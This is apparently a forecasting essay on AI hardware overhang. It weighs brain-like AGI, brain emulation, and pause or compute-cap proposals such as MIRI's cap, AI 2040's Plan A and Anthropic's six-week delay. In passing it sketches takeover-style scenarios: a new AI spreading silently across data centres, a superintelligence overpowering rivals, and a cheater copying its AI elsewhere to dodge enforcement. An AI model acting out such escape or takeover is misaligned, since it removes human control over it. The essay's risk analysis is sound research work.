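A small improvement in a model can have a large effect on what many copies achieve together, even if, as Christiano argues, the old model is nearly as good as the new one. In Tadepalli's model, the 360-fold ceiling that applies when AI can do 90% of research tasks disappears once AI can do them all. The step from 90% to 100% might look like one more model release, but the number of chips would become the main limit only after that step. The change would be less sudden if models mastered the last tasks one at a time over several years, because the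 ceiling would then rise gradually.

The cost of retraining holds AI back less than it seems to. One reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* was reassured that networks cost much more to train than to run, reasoning that an AI that cannot quickly retrain itself cannot quickly improve. Branwen replied that a finished network can learn new tasks from a few examples without retraining. Its owners can also distil it into networks sometimes a hundredth of the size, which would let the same chips run roughly a hundred times as many copies.

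If general AI comes from a different paradigm, scaling has made the potential overhang much larger. Jones estimates that GPT-3 needed about 500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for a year, or 1% of a quarter's data-centre sales. A full quarter's sales in 2020 were therefore about 50,000 V100s, or some 3,000 H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, more than 600 times as many. Price-performance improving at 30% a year explains only a factor of about five over those six years. Nearly all the rest is extra spending, most of it by companies that wanted to train and run language models. If someone had discovered an AGI in 2020 that could run on the equivalent of one H100, three months of new chips would have been enough for a few thousand copies. The same discovery today could draw on an existing stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents.

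Language models also make it less likely that weak versions of a rival kind of AI would take up any of that hardware. A new kind of AI about as capable as GPT-3 would have attracted customers and investors at once in 2020, but nobody would pay for it now, because far better language models cost almost nothing to use. It would stay in the laboratory, running on a few machines, until it was better or cheaper than the best language model at something people wanted. Its owners might then need very little time to expand to a few million machines. The best-known candidate for such a rival is brain-like AGI, as Steven Byrnes imagines it.

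This argument has limits. Companies that already use the chips will bid more to keep them as language models become more valuable. Their higher bids would slow an AI that did only somewhat more with each chip, though they would hardly stop one that did much more. Investors also fund promising research before it has customers, so a rival that was improving quickly would probably get a lot of hardware early.

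The better language models become, the less a rival paradigm could add on arrival. A rival that had gone straight from the laboratory to human-level work in 2020, when the best alternative was GPT-3, would have changed nearly everything. If one does so when language models can already handle most of a researcher's job, millions of copies of it will mostly replace AI workers that are almost as good. To cause a sudden takeoff, the rival would then have to go well beyond the best language models soon after overtaking them.

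## Brain-like AI and brain emulation as possible late breakthroughs

The two best-developed ideas for such a rival both start from the human brain. Brain-like AGI would use the principles by which the brain learns, without copying any particular person's brain. Whole brain emulation would copy a scanned brain connection by connection, perhaps without anyone understanding why those connections produce intelligence. Either could arrive long after the hardware to run it. But a copy of a brain-like AGI might need only one gaming GPU, while an emulation might need a hundred thousand data-centre GPUs, so the overhangs could differ greatly in size even if the delays were the same.

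### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than humans at figuring things out in nearly every field. His test is whether AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this without help from another species, but no AI in 2025 could, and Byrnes doesn't expect more compute, further training or better tools to change that.

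Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The design has to be simple enough for our rather small genome to specify, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations. Since a complete theory would let someone write a program that does what the cortex does, Byrnes concludes that the central idea is still missing.

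The cortex proves that some algorithm can learn this way, but that algorithm may not be very different from those already in use. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. Neurons compute so strangely that researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm in them. The commenter adds that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale rather than design.

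Byrnes expects that the gaming card he thinks could run a brain-like AGI could also train it from scratch. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A card doing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need six years, though his guess of "many months" implies less computation. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which could finish in about 12 days at their rated peak.

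Those ten H100s could then run at most 200 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. The world's AI chips could run up to 800 million, and Byrnes expects enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. Nearly all of the overhang would therefore be on other people's machines, whereas with a language model it would be on the developer's own training cluster.

### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Byrnes thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence from the first version that seems relevant to AGI. He says the AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

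The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, keeps them near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like AGI would have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't start producing grammatical sentences. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far above the best humans.

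Byrnes thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would also keep the AI from doing anything that language models can't, so most of the difficulty would come before anyone was impressed. Once the AI got past that point, its developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in what he calls a "neuroscience overhang", about 100,000 papers describing the brain in great detail.

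In calendar time, he expects the whole stretch to take two years at most. It might take almost no time, because one training run could pass both thresholds in the same week.

This takeoff would be sudden even if the AI never improved its own design. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually assume, in the terms of Bostrom's equation, that recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the AI) is high and rising, but that optimization power (the effort applied to improving it) rises even faster because AIs do the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so a small human team would be enough to produce the takeoff. AIs that could do excellent AI research would appear only towards the end and would shorten an already short period.

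In this account, spare hardware provides much of the gain in capability that other accounts attribute to self-improvement. Byrnes describes the result as something like a million scaled-up, very fast copies of John von Neumann that can share thoughts directly. A team with ten H100s would need many more chips to run anything like that. The team would also have little reason to sell early versions, because it would need little revenue to pay for compute and its engineers could spend their time improving the model instead. So the weaker versions that Christiano expects to absorb spare resources would never reach the market.

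### Would someone have found it already?

A common objection is that such a valuable algorithm could not have gone unnoticed for long. Byrnes admits that very profitable inventions rarely appear many years after they became possible, but he lists exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat shape that became popular in 2025. These are weak comparisons, since few people were looking for better suitcases, while companies have spent many billions of dollars looking for better AI.

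His better example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In 2025 it was still unproved despite a $1 million prize, and Byrnes argued that a proof might be elegant even though it was very hard to find. The hypothesis now has a proof, found with AI in November 2026. This supports his basic point, because generations of mathematicians had missed a proof that existed. A long and well-rewarded search can miss something, so the failure to find a better learning algorithm is only moderate evidence that none exists.

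However, the proof weakens Byrnes's answer to a different objection, that AI agents will discover the new paradigm themselves. He expected language models to be useful research tools, like search engines or the neural-network library PyTorch, but not autonomous researchers. That view is now hard to defend, because OpenAI's agents complete almost half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and AI has contributed to one of the most sought-after results in mathematics.

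Byrnes's second answer holds up better. He is concerned with what happens after the new paradigm is found, and a sudden change would be just as sudden if language models found it.

The size of the overhang depends on who makes the discovery. If AI agents do the searching, more chips make the search faster, which leaves less time for spare hardware to build up. But the discoverer would then probably be a company with a great many chips. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could have run up to 34 million copies, compared with 200 on ten H100s. The new AI could spread across the company's own data centres before anyone outside knew about it.

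### Could language models get there first?

Language models might also become superintelligent before any rival approach is ready. Byrnes disagrees, without giving an argument, and said in 2025 that we would find out quite soon. Since then, METR's time horizons for public models have reached up to 27 hours. This makes his firm "not ever" look riskier than it did, though it doesn't show that language models can run a large project for years without help.

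Slower progress in language models would not necessarily make a rival approach more likely. One commenter points out that neuroscientists have long studied the brain and still haven't found its core algorithm, so if language models stall, AGI may be far off. Another replies that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, by their estimate roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or $200,000 in 2025. They still give only about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if current progress fizzles. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to take 5 to 25 years from 2025, but stresses that nobody knows.

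### Who is looking for a new paradigm

Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from researchers who test ideas on toy models and publish their papers and code openly. Since he wrote that, investors have put a lot of money into private efforts to find it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by late 2025. In an interview that November with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with big computers. But he doubted that research needs the biggest ones. He pointed out that AlexNet used two GPUs and the original transformer experiments used no more than 64.

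Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world works rather than mainly predicting text. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, raised a similar amount for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. Flapping Airplanes, a younger company with $180 million, is trying to make AI learn from far less data, partly by taking ideas from the brain.

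These companies are all well funded. At two dollars an hour, $1 billion would rent 57,000 H100s for a year. A company that spent a tenth of that could run over 100,000 copies of the AI that Byrnes describes on chips it was already renting. The founders have very different ideas about what is missing, and only some of them are looking for anything like the algorithm of the cortex.

### Do new methods need years of refinement?

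In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a new paradigm could arrive but doubts that it would arrive nearly complete. Greenblatt argues, as Christiano does, that a worse version would come first and use a huge amount of compute to make up for its faults. Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before superintelligence fits on a gaming card, a developer with a much bigger cluster will train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. That system might need a thousand times as much training compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and making it more efficient would take time.

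Even if brain-like AI has a simple core, quick progress isn't guaranteed. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with language models, or train it on human writing, which would make it useful sooner and its progress more gradual.

Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He roughly estimates that its strength at Go rose by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level of 7.5 would then take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held throughout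 that range, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

Another commenter argues that because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm may contain something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only a few of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run, or no better than an unskilled worker. A third commenter replies that people copying a finished design may not find the innovations in a useful order. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

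Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI will work badly before it works well, but he thinks nobody will care about the bad versions because they will be worse than language models. He also doubts that imitation would help, because he expects that a person who automatically repeated whatever others said in the same situation would learn less. Greenblatt answers that developers only need some way to benefit from human data, and that humans already learn a great deal from each other.

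Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this analogy suggests language models will do a substantial share of human work before a new method, with vast computing resources, overtakes the best humans within a year or two. That would still be fast, but quite different from a small team surprising an unprepared world.

Existing hardware could train and run Greenblatt's wasteful first version. If training took a thousand times the commenter's figure for a human lifetime, it would use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than xAI used to train Grok 4. If running each copy took a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes's bound, the world's chips could still run up to 800,000 copies. Both views therefore imply a large overhang, but the two sides disagree about how long it would take to get from 800,000 wasteful copies to hundreds of millions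 of efficient ones, and whether anyone else would notice in the meantime.

Byrnes doubts that noticing would help much. He argues that even if mediocre AGIs spread through the economy for five years and took every opportunity they could find, including spare chips, a superintelligence could still outbid or overpower them. Dividing the rise to superintelligence into three or five stages wouldn't change this, in his view, because at least one stage would still open up enormous unused opportunities. This argument is convincing for five stages but less so for fifty. Language models have improved in many small steps, and if a new paradigm did the same, each new version would face competitors almost as capable as itself.

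### What a brain emulation needs

A brain emulation could reach human level without anyone discovering the algorithm that Byrnes describes. The roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) argues that an emulation's builders would need only a full description of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to the others. They would not have to know why the whole brain thinks. The project therefore requires a scan that shows the relevant structure, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running program, and enough compute to run it.

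Scanning a brain takes the place of training, since the emulation starts with what that brain had learned. The emulation's makers would not automatically have a huge training cluster left over, as the developer of a language model does. Unless processing the scan requires a lot of hardware, there will be an overhang only if compute is ready before the scan or the neuroscience.

The compute needed to emulate a brain depends on how much of its detail matters. The table combines Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates with the AI hardware installed at the end of 2026, assuming every chip runs at its rated peak. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

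| What the program models | FLOP/s per copy | Memory per copy | Copies if only arithmetic is limited | Copies if only memory is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 TB | 80 million | 59,000 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 TB | 80,000 | 370 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 TB | 8 | 290 |
| Chemical processes within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 TB | 0 | 3 |

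The roadmap continues down to single molecules, which would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s to simulate. Its more cautious price trend implied that a billion-dollar project could afford the computing power in the second row by about 2023. That was a good forecast, since supercomputers of roughly that speed now typically cost about $600 million, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

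Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the computing power needed to run a moderately detailed model of the human brain, which divides each neuron into five compartments. One copy would need a cluster about as powerful as xAI's original Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. The world's chips could then run about 400 copies, at $200,000 an hour each. There would be an overhang in the sense that the chips to run many copies would already exist, but each copy would cost more to run than it could earn.

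Memory may limit the number of copies. Programs that update a connection only when a signal arrives could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, but they still have to store every connection. Memory has also improved much more slowly than arithmetic. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, today's El Capitan has about 42,400 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, but only about 540 times the memory. At those rates, a project that could barely run one copy in 2004 could run about 42,400 today if arithmetic were the limit, but only about 540 if memory were.

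### Which ingredient comes last?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random futures to see when all the requirements might be met. Each future had its own level of necessary detail, usually close to the third row of the table, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg drew the future price of computing from curves fitted to past data. Serious scanning research began at some point in the next 30 years and typically took about another decade, while the time needed for the neuroscience was much more uncertain. The date of the first emulation was then

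T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Among the modeled futures in which brain emulation succeeded, half had an emulation by 2064, and only 2.4% had one before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg measured the overhang by how many emulations $1 million could buy when the first one worked, because emulations would start to compete with human workers when they cost around $1 million each. When hardware came last, $1 million always bought between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the first emulation used up its project's whole budget. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it bought fewer than 1,000 in the most typical possible futures, but billions in some and 10¹⁶ or more in a few.

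The order in which hardware, neuroscience and scanning become ready also affects how much warning there would be. If hardware comes last, researchers can show that the method works on smaller brains while they wait for bigger computers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that mouse emulations would become affordable 11 to 19 years before human ones, and macaque emulations 3 to 5 years before. If neuroscience comes last, Sandberg notes, success may come suddenly in a field that most people had dismissed. If scanning comes last, a few scanned people might become the templates for nearly all the copies.

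Robin Hanson mainly objected to Sandberg's assumption that the price of computing eventually stops falling, which prevented emulation forever in 51% of futures in an early version of the model. He thought it wildly implausible that growing a brain in a womb would remain cheaper for eons than computing the same thoughts. He also objected that the budget never grew, as if the economy had stopped growing too. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is fifty times the model's maximum, which supports his objection about budgets.

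Sandberg later switched to different price data, which lowered the share of failures to 20%, and added an appendix with no price floor. But the new curves may be too optimistic. In the median future, a dollar in 2100 buys over 10¹⁷ times as much computing as a dollar spent on a supercomputer like El Capitan, while doubling every 18 months until then would multiply the amount by only about 10¹⁵. With the older data, the median for 2100 was about a trillion times lower, and neuroscience came last in 51% of successful futures instead of 35%. The largest overhangs in the model therefore result more from the price curves than from its assumptions about brains.

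Even if prices did not fall so fast, removing the floor would make hardware arrive earlier in many futures. Hardware would then arrive last in fewer futures, so Hanson's criticism implies that an overhang is more likely.

### How far brain emulation has come

Scanning is now mostly a problem of scale. Researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, but only about a cubic millimetre of brain tissue in mice and humans. The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and reviewers had fully checked just 104 of them when the data were first released. Zanichelli and colleagues report that each cell took over 3.5 hours to check. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

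The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and storing the images would take at least 2 × 10²¹ bytes. But newer AI methods have cut important errors by a factor of ten or more, and such a project could use thousands of microscopes in parallel.

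The neuroscience is much harder to speed up with money. A map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds or how its connections change with experience, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. They have recorded about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, and Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain may never be possible. In that case, researchers would have to work out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. Encouragingly, the size of a synapse in mice is a good guide to its strength.

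The worm *C. elegans* shows how long neuroscience can lag behind computing power. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and one modern GPU is more than enough to simulate its about 300 neurons. Yet the best models still reproduce only particular behaviours, so worm emulation is clearly limited by something other than compute.

In September 2026, Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia released a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that programmers soon connected it to the video game Doom. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that such stunts are not uploaded flies. Most of those with available code did not show a full loop from sensing to acting, and the fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

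Computers can already run simulations close to the scale of the human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons with 47.8 trillion connections on about 14,000 GPUs, though the program ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They had no map of individual connections and estimated them from brain scans that show only the links between regions, so the simulation was more a test of the computers than of anyone's understanding of the brain.

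If a moderately detailed model of the brain is enough, neuroscience will probably be the last requirement met, and computing power will become more abundant while researchers work on it. But Zanichelli and colleagues' compute estimates leave out long-term learning, so the emulation they describe could not form new memories. Adding that ability would require more computer memory and more neuroscience. If an emulation also had to include much of the brain's chemistry, hardware could easily be the last requirement met.

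Emulation is unlikely to be the first kind of AGI. According to the project page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and even Maximilian Schons, who now finds human-scale emulation plausible, expects it only within a lifetime. But progress towards emulation could matter sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to help engineers build brain-inspired machines. If a detailed map of the cortex revealed how it learns, programmers might be able to write a brain-like AGI long before anyone could afford to emulate a whole person.

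## How pauses and compute limits change the overhang

The size of an overhang depends on how much hardware has accumulated by the time someone finds the software. A rule that holds back algorithms or training runs while factories keep making chips makes the overhang larger. Also holding back chips keeps it smaller. The table compares four simple cases with having no rule.

| What governments limit | What keeps growing | Effect on the overhang | When the limit ends |
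|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Chips, and algorithms that small experiments can reveal | Widens | Developers can train much larger models on existing chips |
| Chip production | Algorithms | Narrows | The stock grows again from where it stopped |
| Research | Chips | Widens | Researchers resume with far more hardware |
| All three | Very little | Stays near its present size | Progress resumes roughly where it stopped |

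Suppose a ban on research lasts five years and the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. The stock would then be about 120 times as large, and an AGI discovered just after the ban could start with 120 times as many copies as one discovered just before it. Even if buyers stopped raising their budgets, the same budget would buy 3.7 times as much computing at the end of the ban as at the beginning.

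A limit on chip production wouldn't remove the overhang that may already exist. In the middle case above, today's chips could run 4 million copies of an AGI, and stopping all production wouldn't immediately change that.

### The case against pausing

In the usual argument against a pause, governments ban progress in AI capabilities worldwide, then lift the ban completely after five years. Hardware has improved in the meantime, so developers can immediately train much larger models, and capabilities rise sharply until they rejoin their old trend. Safety researchers get less time with each new generation of models, and everyone else gets less time to adapt. On this view, it would be better to continue development while a shortage of compute keeps progress smooth.

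OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) applied similar reasoning to the date of AGI. It favoured an early AGI with a slow takeoff, partly because less spare compute would have built up by then. This plan puts Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion into practice, but it works only if compute stays scarce, and OpenAI has since done much to make it abundant. Speeding up both hardware and software brings AGI closer but doesn't necessarily shrink the overhang.

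One reply is that chip production depends on demand. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPUs, so a ban would reduce orders, by an amount that depends on its terms. If companies could still sell their existing models, they would probably want many more chips, since token use has been growing about tenfold a year. But investors would have less reason to pay for data centres meant for future models. If growth in the stock of chips fell from 2.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the stock would multiply by about 8 over five years instead of 120.

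Another reply is that the extra time may be worth a faster finish. Suppose the takeoff would have lasted two years, and a five-year pause shortens it to six months. People would lose a year and a half with nearly human-level AI but gain five years beforehand. The pause is a bad trade only if each year with those systems is worth more than three years and four months of earlier preparation. That is possible, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models. It was easier to believe in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with much weaker models to study than today's.

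McAleese (2022) guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that each year of delay would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point, but called the figure very uncertain. McAleese also listed a hardware overhang among the things that could raise the risk. If the guess is right, the overhang from a five-year pause would have to add more than five points of risk to outweigh the benefit. A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 points a year, but new technologies such as synthetic biology could add much more.

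### Did other technologies leap ahead after a pause?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress in a technology while an important input to it kept improving. If the overhang argument is right, the technology should have caught up quickly once the obstacle was gone. He looked through several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on costs and production and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress.

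The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but never quite reached the old trend before progress stopped again. Very little money was at stake, since even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. With more at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

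Optical cables fit the expected curve better, because progress paused and then rapidly returned to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, since moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three changes at once, while most earlier steps had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, each time engineers replaced a design that had stopped improving. Both cases are poor models for a government pause, though they resemble the late arrival of a new paradigm.

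The United States completely banned alcohol during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, and then completely reversed the ban. Industry improved a great deal in those years, so alcohol could have suddenly become cheaper afterwards. Heninger found no good data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it. A later exchange under the LessWrong version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* was about navies between the world wars. The American navy may have shown something like an overhang, but the other great powers' navies did not, and the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

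Heninger concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and suggested several reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the rules that replaced it are still stricter than those before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. Even supporters of nuclear power don't expect a full catch-up. They hope lighter regulation would make reactors ten times cheaper, but if the price trend of the 1960s had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper.

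Very few of the study's several hundred graphs show the right kind of pause, so it is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. It mainly shows that history contains almost no clean tests. A reader of the AI Impacts essay also pointed out that research into the technology itself limits progress in most technologies, whereas compute may limit progress in AI, and compute will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

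Two earlier surpluses of AI training compute are partial precedents. Developers took about four years to use up the hundredfold surplus they had after GPT-3, and about a year to use up the one after o1. A five-year pause with unchecked chip growth would leave a surplus of similar size. Developers might use it up faster because they would have had five years to plan, but they would still need months to train the models.

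### MIRI's cap on training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous AI research, but people could keep using current, safe applications. Since the members would not trust each other, much of the plan concerns verification.

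The cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a five-hundredth of that used to train Grok 4. At 30% of their rated speed, a thousand H100s would reach it in 19 days, and all the world's AI chips together in about 42 seconds. The cap alone would therefore leave an enormous amount of hardware for running models.

MIRI wants to restrict research as well because better algorithms would gradually make the cap ineffective. It assumes that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a developer could match Grok 4 while staying within the cap. MIRI still acknowledges that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

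Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms argues that this ban may be less necessary than MIRI thinks. If most past gains appeared only because training runs kept growing, progress under a fixed cap should be slower. The note cites estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute budgets developers had, but only 155 times more efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer and can't be repeated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han found in small experiments, matching Grok 4 under the cap would take 14 years. At the lowest estimate, 1.3-fold a year, it would take 24 years.

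Those low rates come from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller than the cap allows, so progress just below the cap could well be faster. The argument also provides little evidence about a completely different kind of AI. Byrnes expects training a brain-like AGI to take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the cap. Scale dependence therefore weakens the case for restricting research on language models much more than the case for restricting the search for a new paradigm that needs little compute.

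The agreement could also store up progress for later. Some algorithms found under the cap might work far better in larger runs, but researchers would discover this only after the cap ended. They could then exploit new hardware and these older algorithms at the same time.

### More compute and slower algorithms in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

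Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing for Plan A, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would then train more capable models under a capability limit that rises at the same rate for everyone. In the mid-2030s the limit would stop rising at the level of top human geniuses, and millions to billions of these AIs would spend years working on alignment and other problems.

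Most of the improvement is supposed to come from compute, as training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Companies must publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought doubts that regulators could hold algorithms back, because larger training runs make good ideas easier to notice and bring new ones within reach. If an algorithm's advantage grew with compute as quickly as the transformer's did, it would be about 100 times greater at 10³² FLOP than at 10²⁶ at the rate implied by the gains the note quotes, or about 30 times greater by the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues.

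Tom Davidson raises a more direct objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan pauses software progress just before AI can rapidly improve itself, while hardware keeps accumulating. By AI 2040's figures, the compute stock grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes a later intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Whoever broke the agreement could also start using the published algorithms that the consortium had banned.

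The chips would already be in use, running the genius-level AIs. Normally this would make the change less abrupt, because weaker AIs would already have made the easy improvements. Here the agreement forbids them to make those improvements, so many would still be available when the agreement broke down.

The estimate of less than a day is hard to believe. A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, no amount of compute will make it faster. Compressing a year into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay at the first attempt. Two weeks is less extreme, but still much shorter than a single training run for a leading model today.

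AI 2040 relies on the threat of destroying data centres to deter cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other could withdraw permission and destroy the data centres. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. That government would lose its own data centres in return, and probably the factories and robots that could rebuild them. The cheater might also have already copied its new AI elsewhere. I find this the most serious problem with the plan, because a cheater needs the other side to hesitate for only a few days.

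*AI 2040* argues against a complete halt because arms control agreements often fail within a few decades, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous models in secret. Chips that inspectors miss are another danger. If they missed 1.5% of today's stock, that would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents, as many as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. *AI 2040* calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

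### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic limited its own training runs on a very small scale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to safety work.

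In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause but wants to slow down. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay will probably set capabilities back by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its other research, and it still has plenty of uses for its chips. One reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of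 training anyway.

A postponed training run can make up for some of the delay by using more hardware and better algorithms. As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's hardware grows 2.6-fold a year, the world's rate, the company will have about 12% more after six weeks. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they will be about 14% more efficient by then. A run that starts in January instead of November can therefore use the equivalent of about 27% more compute. The fear of a jump after a pause is based on the same mechanism, but the effect here is too small to worry about.

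Lifland expects a larger effect from a waiting period, during which a company may not use its newest model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout the takeoff, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts a delay of about two weeks in the full automation of AI research and four weeks in the automation of nearly all office work. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A waiting period has more effect because it interrupts the use of AI to improve AI with every new model.

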